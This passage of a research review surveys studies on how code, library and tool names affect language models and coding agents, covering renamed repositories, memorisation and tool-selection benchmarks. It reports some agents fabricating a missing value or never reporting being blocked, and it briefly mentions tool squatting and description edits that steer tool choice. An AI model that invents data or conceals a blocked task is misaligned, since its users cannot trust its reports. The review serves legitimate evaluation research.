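A model that gives the answer suggested by a misleading name may have misread the code because of the name, or it may have worked out what the code does and still answered according to the name. The two failures look the same in a test of accuracy. Better tracing of the code would help with the first, while changing the request might be enough for the second.

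The correct comments beside wrong names in the deobfuscation study are good evidence that the second kind of failure occurs. But asking a model to restore code partly encourages it to keep the names, so the result may not hold for tasks where the model has to say what the code does.

The other studies make such a failure plausible in smaller models but don't demonstrate it. Vasson and colleagues' probes show that models encode much of a variable's behaviour even when its name is uninformative. Abdelsalam and colleagues show that a misleading cue can change the answer. But the cue also changed activity at the code's own tokens, so some of their models may have misread the code rather than overruled a correct reading. Vasson and colleagues also cite a study by Rai and colleagues on balancing parentheses rather than names, in which faulty components of a model overrode others that had computed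 the right answer.

A more direct test would combine probing and patching on the same programs. Researchers could train a probe to read the code's true output from the model's activations, then apply it to runs where the model gave the answer suggested by a misleading name. If the probe found the true output, the model probably computed it. Patching could then show whether strengthening that information changes the model's answer.

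## Coding agents in renamed repositories and unfamiliar libraries

A coding agent works in a repository, the full collection of a project's files, so it can check what a name means, unlike a model that receives only one snippet. To find out whether `apply_discount` applies a discount, it can open the function's definition, look at the code that calls it, or run it on an example. It can also run tests after an edit and correct its mistakes.

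In a repository, though, agents also use names to find code. There may be thousands of files, too many to read, so an agent usually searches for words from the task. It can check a name against the code only after it has found that code. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the files that agents opened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects, where tests decide whether the agent's change works. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. The reports may have contained good search terms, or the model may already have known these projects.

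### Renaming a repository that the model may remember

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first tested whether models remember the tasks. They gave each model a task's ID and a few parts of the bug report, without any code, then revealed more of the report each round. Human judges looked for details in its responses that the prompt had not yet included. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the actual fix or its tests. The 18% figure is stronger evidence, because a model can sometimes guess a file name from a bug report.

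Their framework, SchrodingerRepo, then makes a familiar repository look unfamiliar without changing what the code does. It makes four kinds of change:

- rewording the bug report
- replacing the project's own names, including those of files and folders
- reordering functions and classes within a file
- rewriting the code near the bug in an equivalent form.

The renaming software collects names from the parsed code, except Python's own names and those of external libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word with the same substitute wherever it appears, keeping the style of capitalisation. In the web framework Django, for example, "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", so the agent sees `LedgerSuite` instead of `QuerySet`.

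Only the agent sees the new names. A translator substitutes them in the code, error messages and bug report, and converts the names in the agent's commands back before the real code runs. The report and the code therefore still match, so a search for `LedgerSuite` works, but a search for a name the model remembers from Django fails.

The table gives Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues used mini-swe-agent, a simple framework in which the model works by running shell commands, and averaged the results over three differently transformed versions of each task.

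| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Replaced names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% with all four changes. This 14.4-point drop was the largest in the study, but the researchers ran this model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. On the full benchmark, the other models dropped by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

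Replacing names did more harm than any other single change, and for DeepSeek it accounted for the whole loss. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the renaming covered the whole repository, while the reordering and rewriting affected only the files or code that the correct fix changes.

The agents also took 33% to 112% more actions and read two to three times as many input tokens when only the names changed. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions that two of the models took under all four changes. More than 80% were moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small experiments, and the rest were editing and testing.

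In one Django task, for example, the bug was that Django overwrote a user-defined method whose name had the form `get_FOO_display`. In the original repository, the agent searched for that pattern in the folder `django/db/models` and quickly found the faulty line. In the transformed version, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models` and the pattern had become `render_%s_label`. There, the agent listed folders, searched source and test files, and built a small reproduction of the bug before submitting the same fix. This took 217 actions, compared with 37 in the original repository.

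### Memory or understanding

As in the output-prediction tests, the original names may have helped the agent either recall memorised answers or understand what the code does. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 110 tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could not have memorised because they were created after its release. If new names make code harder to understand, the agent should solve fewer of these tasks too.

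On the newer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 (17.27%) both with and without the four changes. The number of actions it took rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that much of the loss on the older tasks came from blocking the model's memory, and makes faults in the translator a less likely cause.

The control is small, though. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss in the control would be only four or five tasks, which could go undetected because of chance variation. The control also covered only one model, and a new task can still come from an old project whose layout and vocabulary the model knows. The paper does report that effort rose more in popular, long-established repositories, which again suggests that memory plays a role.

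A second test gives some support to the other explanation, since names seem to help some agents with more than recalling a fix. The agents answered 144 questions about how three public projects work, a task in which remembering a bug fix helps little. Replacing the names lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4, but DeepSeek's only from 73.0 to 72.5.

Even with all four changes, the agents kept between three quarters and nine tenths of their original success on SWE-bench Verified, so most of that success did not require the familiar names. Some of it may still have relied on memory that the changes did not block.

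### Gentler renaming, decoys and messy code

Gentler renaming had no clear effect on success. Drăgoi's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 25 tasks from two Java projects, running each version ten times. A metamorphic transformation is a change to the input that should leave the result the same. Drăgoi replaced about 900 names per task with names close in meaning, suggested by a language model. The average score rose 2.6 points for Claude Code and fell 0.3 for Codex, and neither change was statistically significant.

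Repeated runs of the same task varied more than that, with an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. The score was the share of a project's tests that passed, including tests that had passed before the agent started, so an agent could miss the bug and still score highly. The renaming covered only the files in the correct fix and those within two steps of them, so the agents could still find familiar code elsewhere.

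Drăgoi suggests that agents are more robust than models working without tools because they can explore and get feedback from tests. In support, he cites a study by de Koning and colleagues in which seven models repaired Java programs without tools and lost between 4.1% and 16.0% of their success after similar changes. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (Hrubec and Cito, 2026) also reports a clear loss in a system that cannot explore, which gives the model a large block of code and asks for a fix in one call. To save money, Hrubec and Cito shortened the code through steps such as deleting comments and spaces and giving variables short names. Input fell by 42%, and success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 12 points from about 50%. The deleted comments may explain part of that loss. None of these studies tested the same model on the same renamed tasks with and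 without tools, so the benefit of exploring is plausible but unmeasured.

Names can also mislead an agent's search. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,280 runs with four models, two agent frameworks and two benchmarks. Some of the changes made to the code added decoys, such as an unused method named after something in the bug report. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the report and was misled by several unused pieces of text that contained it. In another, MiniMax M2.5 looked through the project's history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and undid it before fixing the bug.

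Success fell by as much as 6.7 points, but the fall was statistically significant in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark. Costs rose in more of the combinations, by up to 23%. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of renaming, because each altered repository received three changes drawn at random from a list of 14, and only one of the 14 renamed local variables. About four in five repositories therefore kept their original variable names.

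Li and colleagues made harsher changes in *RepoMirage*. They renamed the file that needed fixing, put near-copies of it nearby, routed imports through chains of extra files and moved constants into separate data files. The average success rate across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened 13.2 files per task instead of 4.8. Agents would have had more to read even with perfect names, so the drop reflects the extra structure as well as the names.

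In everyday code, poor naming usually comes with other kinds of mess. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built clean and messy versions of six repositories and ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks. Three of the repositories were private, so the model could not have memorised them. Claude Code succeeded equally often on both versions, but on clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The messy versions also had longer functions, duplicated logic and unused code, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from names.

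These results don't necessarily conflict. Drăgoi's new names kept most of the original meaning, while SchrodingerRepo's ranged from close substitutes, such as "label" for "display", to unrelated words, such as "Ledger" for "Query". In a well-known project, unrelated names keep the model from relying on its memory of the code, remove useful meaning and add false meaning at the same time. The two studies also used different models, programming languages and scores. To isolate the effect of a name's meaning, researchers would have to give the same agent near-synonyms, anonymous names and misleading names in private code the model had never seen.

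### Migrating to a library the model has never seen

An unfamiliar library poses the opposite problem, because the model has no memory to lose. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, treat an edit as depending on a set of facts, such as a function's new name or a value that a test expects. An agent can have a fact because it has read it recently or because the model holds it in parametric memory, which is what the model retains from training. They call the number of facts it has from neither source the "coherence debt" of the edit:

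$$D = |C \setminus (R \cup K)|$$

Here $C$ is the set of facts the edit needs, $R$ is the set of facts in recent context, and $K$ is the set of facts in memory. Suppose an edit needs five facts. The agent has two of them in recent context and two in memory, with one fact in both. It therefore has three of the five, so $D$ is 2.

To control both sources, the researchers invented four libraries, one each for Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript, and asked models to move code from version 1 to version 2. Each migration had 12 requirements that software could check. For example, in the Python library, Kestrix, `strict = True` had to become `mode = 'strict'`. In one condition, the models received only a description of the task, with no files or tools. In the other, the prompt also contained the exact rules and the source code.

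A fifth invented library, Flareforge, resembled something the models had already learned. The researchers also used a real migration of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, and a renamed copy of that migration in which `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`.

| Library | Rules and code supplied? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four invented libraries | No | 0 of 154 trials complete; every trial met 0 of 12 requirements |
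| Four invented libraries | Yes | 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of 12 |
| Flareforge | No | most often 3 of 12 |
| Pydantic | No | 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 of 79 tests |
| Renamed Pydantic | No | 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24 of 79 tests |

The first two rows are unsurprising, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge. A model can't guess arbitrary rules, and once it has them it only needs to follow them. Outputs passed the checks if they contained particular pieces of text, so a model could score well by copying the rules carefully. Even so, only 213 of the 300 trials met all 12 requirements.

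Functions in Flareforge return a "result" that holds either a value or an error, a standard convention in the languages Rust and Elm. The models evidently recognised the convention and met a quarter of the requirements, but they missed the rename specific to this library. A familiar style can therefore help a model with the general shape of the code but not with the exact names.

The Pydantic results show how much a model's knowledge of a library depends on the library's names. The renamed library behaved the same way, but the models could no longer connect it with what they remembered. The tests they still passed covered ordinary application code, and the ones they failed needed the renamed rules for validation, settings and configuration. All seven model families passed the same 24 tests, but this may be due more to the tests than to the models, since any competent programmer who didn't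 know the new names would probably pass the tests that don't need them and fail the others.

None of the trials in the table involved an agent that could look things up. Agents did have tools in a small test on a version of the Pydantic task padded with irrelevant code. Claude Code completed 1 of 6 migrations with the original names and 0 of 3 with new ones, while Codex completed 2 of 6 with the original names and 2 of 3 with new ones. These samples are too small to show whether tools solve the problem.

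### Old names that come back

In 52 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues also renamed only part of a library, changing 5, 10 or all 19 symbols in a set. Many of the resulting programs failed to load, so the researchers examined how the model handled each renamed symbol. They called the handling correct if the code used only the supplied name, stale if it used only the original, mixed if it used both, and invented if it used some other name. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the two shares they report.

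| Symbols renamed | Correct | Mixed | Stale or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% | 43% |

Invented names appeared only when more than five symbols had changed, so the 62% in the first row were all stale. With a few changes, the models mostly wrote the old names. With more, they often used the new name in one place and the old one in another, which is hardly better, because calling a function by a name that no longer exists will usually crash the program. The share of correct names never rose, even when every name in the set had changed.

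The old names accurately described what the functions did and were wrong only because this version of the library no longer used them, so this failure is different from misreading a misleading name. The same thing could happen whenever a real library renames its functions after a model's training ends.

### When a fact is missing

An agent can look up a new name only if it is written down somewhere. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents tools and eight groups of files, where each group depended on one random number stored in a separate file. When they removed some of the numbers, the agents failed exactly the tests that depended on them. With half of the numbers removed, the typical run passed 16 of 32 tests.

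When all the numbers were missing, the agents differed greatly in how often they reported it. In Claude Code, Opus reported that it was blocked in 8 of 8 runs, Sonnet in 2 of 8 and Haiku in 1 of 8. GPT-5 in Codex never did, and it produced a wrong migration every time. In three runs, Haiku created the missing file with a made-up value. An agent that behaves this way with an undocumented library will probably guess a plausible name, and its user may not find out until something fails.

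An agent that can read the code may still give more weight to the accompanying text. In 39 trials, a written style guide contradicted the working code in the same repository, and the agents followed the guide on every disputed point, even where that meant writing worse code. Following a project's written rules is reasonable, so this is not the same mistake as trusting a false name.

### Searching a library for expected names

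Knowing the name of a function is often not enough to call it. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes a test in which three models were given the names of functions from two little-known Python libraries and had to write each function's signature, the exact list of parameters it accepts. The paper reports uniformly low recall. Some of the successes may have been guesses, since the signature of a function with one simple parameter is easy to guess.

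An agent has to identify a function before it can look up its signature. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, gave agents established libraries and programming tasks that those libraries make much shorter. Given a brief prompt to use the library and write little code, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of trials. When it did open the library, it searched for function names it expected to find, so it missed features it didn't remember. It never saw 36% of the library functions and other symbols an expert's solution used. A more detailed prompt, which included an instruction to read the documentation, cut that share to 5%.

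Luna's programs were no less correct under the brief prompt, passing 85.9% of the tests compared with 84.5% under the detailed prompt. But they were longer and more complicated because Luna reimplemented functionality the library already provided.

Agents also tend to reproduce familiar designs when they write libraries. Orlanski and colleagues asked agents to design 15 libraries from descriptions that left the functions and names open, and in 11 cases the agents arrived at the same main design as the established library. For a Rust command-line option parser, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 copied the style of the popular library clap, down to names such as `Command::new`. These familiar designs could make the libraries easier for other models to guess, but Orlanski and colleagues did not test the effect of the names separately.

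## Tool-calling agents when tool names change

A coding agent has to find the code it needs, whereas a tool-calling agent receives a list of its tools with descriptions. If the descriptions are accurate, an agent that reads them could choose the right tool with almost any names. Researchers test this by changing the names but not the descriptions.

### Ways to change a tool's name

Suppose an agent has a tool named `send_email`, described as "Send an email to a recipient", and another named `search_recipes`. A researcher can change the names in several ways:

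- use different words with a similar meaning, such as `msg_dispatch`
- use a meaningless string, such as `func_17`
- corrupt a name, for example by misspelling it
- swap the two names, so that `search_recipes` sends email
- keep both names and add a tool with a similar one, such as `send_email_template`.

Replacing a tool's name with a meaningless string forces the agent to rely on the description, while swapping names between tools makes the names contradict the descriptions. Adding a similar tool leaves the original name accurate, but the agent can no longer choose safely from the names alone.

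Ye and colleagues published RoTBench, an early benchmark of this kind, in 2024. According to *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026), it corrupts the names of tools and parameters at several levels of severity. Later studies usually test one kind of change at a time, which makes it easier to see what causes a drop in performance.

### When the description has to do the work

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) takes questions about 11 databases, each question paired with a correct database query, and converts the queries into tool calls in three ways. SLOT-BIRD has seven general tools, such as `filter_data`, which the agent adapts by filling in arguments. SEL-BIRD splits these into narrower tools, including a separate one for fetching each column of a table. REST-BIRD has one tool for each question, such as a tool that returns the ratio of free school meals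 in a county.

The researchers then replaced every tool name with a numbered placeholder such as `FUNC_17` and every argument name with one such as `ARG_1`. The agents, built on models from 2024, made one call at a time and saw the result before planning the next.

| Version | Tools offered per question | Calls needed | Questions answered, original names | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
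| SLOT-BIRD | 7 | 2.7 | 6–15% | nearly zero |
| SEL-BIRD | 49 | 2.9 | 5–17% | nearly zero |
| REST-BIRD | 125 | 1 | 32–50% | about 3% lower |

Elder and colleagues attribute this pattern to the tool descriptions. A REST-BIRD description such as "Get free meal count ratio for a given county" almost restates the user's question, so the agent loses little without the name. The descriptions in the other two versions are more generic and harder to interpret. The number of tools can't explain the pattern, because the agents handled the change best where they had the most tools to choose from.

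REST-BIRD questions also need only one call, while the others need nearly three, so errors can accumulate in the others. Accumulation alone doesn't explain a fall to nearly zero, though. If placeholders lowered the success of each call by 3%, three calls would lower overall success by only about 9%.

The collapse may be less dramatic than it looks, for two reasons. The agents answered at most 17% of the SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD questions before the renaming, so their scores could not fall far. Some descriptions also refer to arguments by name, such as the one for `sort_data`, which mentions `key_name`. If the researchers left such references unchanged when they renamed the arguments, the descriptions would have become confusing as well as generic.

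### Agents trained on recorded sessions

Developers often train an agent to imitate the recorded actions of a stronger model performing tasks. These recordings are called trajectories, and the method is called trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning). Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* that the recordings often use the same action names as the tests developers run later. An agent that has only learned when to write the word "click" can therefore get the same score as one that has learned what `click` does.

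Their test, PIPE, separates the two by renaming the actions in 16 environments, six from the AgentBench benchmark and ten from AgentGym. They include databases, text games, a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). ALFWorld and WebShop appear in both benchmarks, in different versions.

Each environment has one version that replaces action names with synonyms and one that replaces them with meaningless symbols. In AgentGym's ALFWorld, for example, "take" becomes "grab" in the first and "z2" in the second. As in SchrodingerRepo, software translates the new names back, so the actions work as before. An agent that uses an old name gets an error. Several people reviewed the synonyms, but some of the synonyms, such as "unseal" for "open", are less natural than the originals.

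If $s_0$ is the agent's original score, $s_1$ its score with synonyms and $s_2$ its score with symbols, the gap reported in the results is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

The table shows scores for AgentBench's version of WebShop, where agents score higher when they choose a product that better fits the request. A negative gap means the agent did worse after renaming. The AgentLM models are versions of Llama 2 trained partly on AgentBench trajectories, and Agent-FLAN was also trained on AgentBench data.

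| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 | −53.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | −57.4 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 | −49.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 | −39.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | −18.5 |

WebShop has only two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming them "query" and "select" made the AgentLM models lose almost all their ability to do WebShop tasks. Tajdini and colleagues found a similar drop when they renamed the same actions for AgentLM-7B, which also failed when they swapped the two names.

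GPT-5-mini is an exception among the agents that Gu and colleagues class as untrained. Its score barely changed when tools were renamed with synonyms, but it failed almost completely when they were renamed with symbols. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, its score fell from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms and 7.3 with symbols. The cause is unclear, but the model never used an old name there, so habit doesn't explain that fall. Renaming changed its score much less in most other environments.

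### The same model before and after training

The models in the WebShop table differ in much more than trajectory training. For a fairer comparison, Gu and colleagues also trained four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on AgentGym trajectories and tested each one before and after training. These are the results for Qwen3-8B in three environments, including SciWorld, which simulates science experiments.

| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
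|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

In WebShop, training helped a lot regardless of what the actions were called, so the model must have learned much more than the names. In SciWorld, training raised the score by 26 points with the original names, but only by about 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. In ALFWorld, it raised the score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10 to 15 points with new ones. Testing only with the original names would have shown an improvement in all three.

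The other three models also became more sensitive to renaming in ALFWorld and SciWorld. Results from some of the smaller environments are less reliable. Movie and Weather have only 20 tasks each, so a single task is worth five points.

Many of the trained agents' errors came from using the old names. When synonyms replaced the tool names in SciWorld, Gemma 3 4B used an old name about 13 times per task after training, up from 0.15 before. In one ALFWorld run, a trained agent wrote "go to desk 1" and got an error message with an instruction to use "navigate to" instead, but it then wrote "go to drawer 1".

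Models without trajectory training can also keep using an old name if it is common enough elsewhere. In SQLGym, where agents write database queries, the only name replaced with a symbol was the `sql` label at the start of a code block. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B without trajectory training still wrote `sql` about once per task, presumably because they had seen it many times in ordinary documents.

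### Measuring a preference for old names

Gu and colleagues also gave agents both names for each action at the same time and counted which they used. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + 1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)} + 1}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks, and $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ count the uses of each kind of name in task $k$. A value of 1 means no overall preference. Suppose an agent uses a new name once in a short task and old names 20 times in a long one. The two ratios are 0.5 and 21, and the formula gives about 3.2. An ordinary average would give 10.75, almost entirely because of the long task.

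Training raised the measure in SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. But in AgentBench's WebShop, it was close to 1 for the two AgentLM models tested, even though the AgentLM family's performance there collapsed when the old names were unavailable. The researchers ran every test twice, listing the old names first in one run and the new names first in the other, so an agent that always used whichever names came first would also score about 1. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that an agent can manage without the old names.

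Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions mean when there are few actions and many examples, and rely on memorised names when there are many actions. SciWorld, with 26 renamed items, fits this explanation, as does TextCraft, a crafting game with three actions and small losses. AgentBench's WebShop doesn't fit, because it had the largest collapse in performance despite having only two actions.

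Some of the evidence is also more about answer format than tool names. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, the researchers renamed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which introduce the parts of each reply. In AgentGym's ALFWorld and SciWorld, they renamed the actions themselves, so the before-and-after results there are more relevant to tools.

### Tools with unexpected or similar names

Newer models also make more mistakes when a tool has an unexpected name. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 requests, each with at most ten tools and one correct choice. They changed one thing at a time and counted how often the model chose the wrong tool or one that wasn't on the list.

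| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| New name for the correct tool | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| Reworded description | 31.5% | 29.3% |
| Two or three similarly named tools added | 38.0% | 36.0% |

Four recent, stronger models had much lower error rates with the original names, between 3.9% and 8.6%. New names still raised their error rates to between 19.6% and 31.4%, though the problem was smaller than for the weaker models.

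This was a harsh test because the new names shared no content words with the old ones. For example, `currency_conversion.get_rate` became `fx_historical_lookup`, and `book_flight` became `trip_reservation`. Some of the new names are less informative than the originals, so part of the drop in performance may come from losing a good name, as in the experiments on code. But the descriptions still stated what the tools did, so the model had enough information to choose correctly.

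In the test with similar names, `book_flight` appeared beside `book_flight_insurance` and `flight_price_alert`. The added tools did different jobs, but their descriptions partly overlapped with the correct tool's description. They also made the tool list longer, so the higher error rate doesn't come from the names alone.

Qi and colleagues then examined what models expect a tool to be called. They removed the tool list, asked each of six models for a tool call ten times per request, and recorded the name it gave most often. On average, that name appeared in 61% to 78% of the answers, depending on the model. When the list contained the expected tool, error rates were low. When the researchers replaced it with an equivalent tool under another name, errors rose with the strength of the model's expectation, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.72. The replacement tools also had rewritten descriptions,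 so this part of the study doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

These expectations are a form of parametric memory and resemble the coding agents' habit of searching a library for function names they already expect. They can also grow stronger when developers try to improve tool use. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods for reducing wrong tool calls, each tuned on tools with their original names. All five lowered the error rate on those tools but raised it by 2 to 9 percentage points when the tools were renamed. PIPE likewise found that practice with one set of names can make an agent worse with another. Function masking, which trains models on randomly named tools, is meant to prevent this.

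### Choosing between equivalent tools

In marketplaces for online services, several tools may do the same job. Choosing any of them is correct, so researchers can study what influences a model's choice separately from its mistakes. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of five equivalent tools from the marketplace RapidAPI, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They gave every request to a model five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

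They measured bias as the distance between a model's choices and an even split. If $P_i$ is the share of requests for which the model chose tool $i$ out of $K$ tools, the bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

With five tools, a model that always chose the same one would score 0.8, and an even split would score 0. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so 25% to 37% of their choices would have to move to another tool to make the split even. The same formula applied to list positions gave a position bias between 0.17 and 0.50. Position affected choices more when a model did not clearly favour one tool.

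The researchers changed names, descriptions and parameters separately to find out which part of the interface affected the choice of tool in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. They replaced the names with random strings, or shuffled them among the five tools so that each tool had a competitor's name, and they changed the descriptions in similar ways. They used the same kind of distance to measure how much each model's choices changed.

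For Gemini, scrambling all the descriptions and parameter text shifted choices by 0.45 on average, and scrambling only the description of the tool it chose most often shifted them by 0.42. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted them by 0.34. Changing only the names had a smaller effect that varied more between groups of tools, and changing only the parameters had the smallest. Descriptions also mattered more than names for GPT-3.5. Faghih and colleagues, whom both Blankenstein and Tajdini cite, found that models tend to choose the first of several identical tools, and that editing a tool's description can make agents choose it over its equivalents.

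This result can be reconciled with Qi and colleagues' finding that new names did more harm than new descriptions, because the two studies changed descriptions differently and looked at different outcomes. Qi and colleagues reworded the descriptions but kept them accurate, while Blankenstein and colleagues replaced them with random text. Random text removes much more information from a description than from a name, because descriptions contain more. A renamed tool can cause an error if the model writes the old name, but in a group of equivalent tools the model may choose another one that works. Descriptions may therefore have more influence on which tool a model prefers, while familiar names have more influence on whether it writes a valid call.

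Names and descriptions only partly explain which tools the models prefer. The best single predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request, but a statistical model using seven features of the tools explained less than 40% of the variation. Some bias remained even when the researchers scrambled all the names and text.

Familiarity from training is another possible cause. After the researchers further trained Qwen3-8B on text full of references to one language-identification tool, the model chose that tool for 12.8% of requests, up from 0.6%. The text covered both the tool's name and its description, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two either.

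### Faulty results do more harm than new names

Tool names are one of several things that can go wrong when an agent calls tools. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 16 locally run tools. They disrupted different parts of the tool-calling process at three levels of severity and measured how often the models completed the task.

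| What the researchers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool interface | 91.8% |
| User's request | 77.3% |
| Run-time conditions, such as timeouts | 68.8% |
| Results returned by the tool | 45.5% |

Interface changes, which included new names, vaguer descriptions and blurred boundaries between similar tools, did the least harm on average. When only the names changed, success was 93.0%, about five points below normal. Faulty tool results, such as missing or contradictory fields, were the biggest problem for every model. A developer with limited time might therefore gain more from making tool outputs clear than from improving tool names.

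The size of the difference depends on how severe the researchers made each fault. In the hardest category, where the returned data had parts missing, the models succeeded only 14.2% of the time. A person who checked 60 of these cases could recover the answer at least partly in 68% of them, but in only 35% of the most severe ones, so some failures were unavoidable. The renamed tools, however, still had descriptions, so the agent could in principle choose correctly. The mildest new names were also readable aliases, which helps explain why the losses were smaller than in Qi and colleagues' test.

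ToolRobustBench also tests only one tool call at a time. In a longer task, an agent may use a renamed tool dozens of times, and if it keeps writing the old name, it can waste most of its steps. In PIPE, the largest losses occurred on tasks with many steps, in agents with a particular kind of training. The two studies are compatible, since new names may lower a general-purpose model's score by only a few points on a single call and still severely impair a specialised agent trained with one set of names.

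Of the failures caused by interface changes, 89.1% were choices of the wrong tool. In a small follow-up, Zheng and colleagues added explicit aliases beside the altered names, and the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini completed rose from 21 to all 30. For those tasks at least, the model could evidently do the work once it could identify the tool.

### From tests to deployed agents

In a test, an agent loses a mark for choosing the wrong tool, but in deployment the consequences depend on the kind of mistake. Calling a tool by a name that no longer exists usually produces an error, which the agent may be able to correct. Choosing a similarly named tool is more dangerous because the call runs. An agent that confuses `book_flight` with `book_flight_insurance` could buy something the user didn't ask for. An attacker could also create this confusion through tool squatting, which means offering a tool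 under a name that looks trustworthy.

These studies used controlled tests and did not examine the records of deployed agents, so they can't show how often names cause real accidents. It would also be difficult to trace a particular accident to a name, because the agent receives the name, the description and the user's request together, and any of them could have prompted the call. An investigator would need the tool list exactly as the agent received it, and would have to rerun the task several times with only the name changed.

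## Names that work as instructions

The experiments so far mostly treat names as signals of meaning. Structured output allows a cleaner test of names as instructions, because software can force a model to write a particular field name and then let it choose the content. Researchers can therefore change the name and keep everything else the same.

### How software forces a name into the output

A program that reads a model's answers usually needs them in a fixed format, such as a JSON object with the fields `steps` and `answer`. Constrained decoding guarantees this format. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary. The software removes the tokens that would break the format and rescales the others so that their probabilities add up to 1. If $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$, and $V_t$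 is the set of tokens the format allows there, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)$$

and every other token gets 0. Suppose a field accepts only `true` or `false`, and the model gives these probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 going to words such as "probably". Then $Z_t$ is 0.4, and the two allowed tokens end up with 0.75 and 0.25. In the middle of a field's name the format often allows only one continuation, which then gets a probability of 1, however low it was before.

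The software fixes the key, but the model still chooses much of the value. The model bases each new token on all the text so far, including the key that the software made it write.

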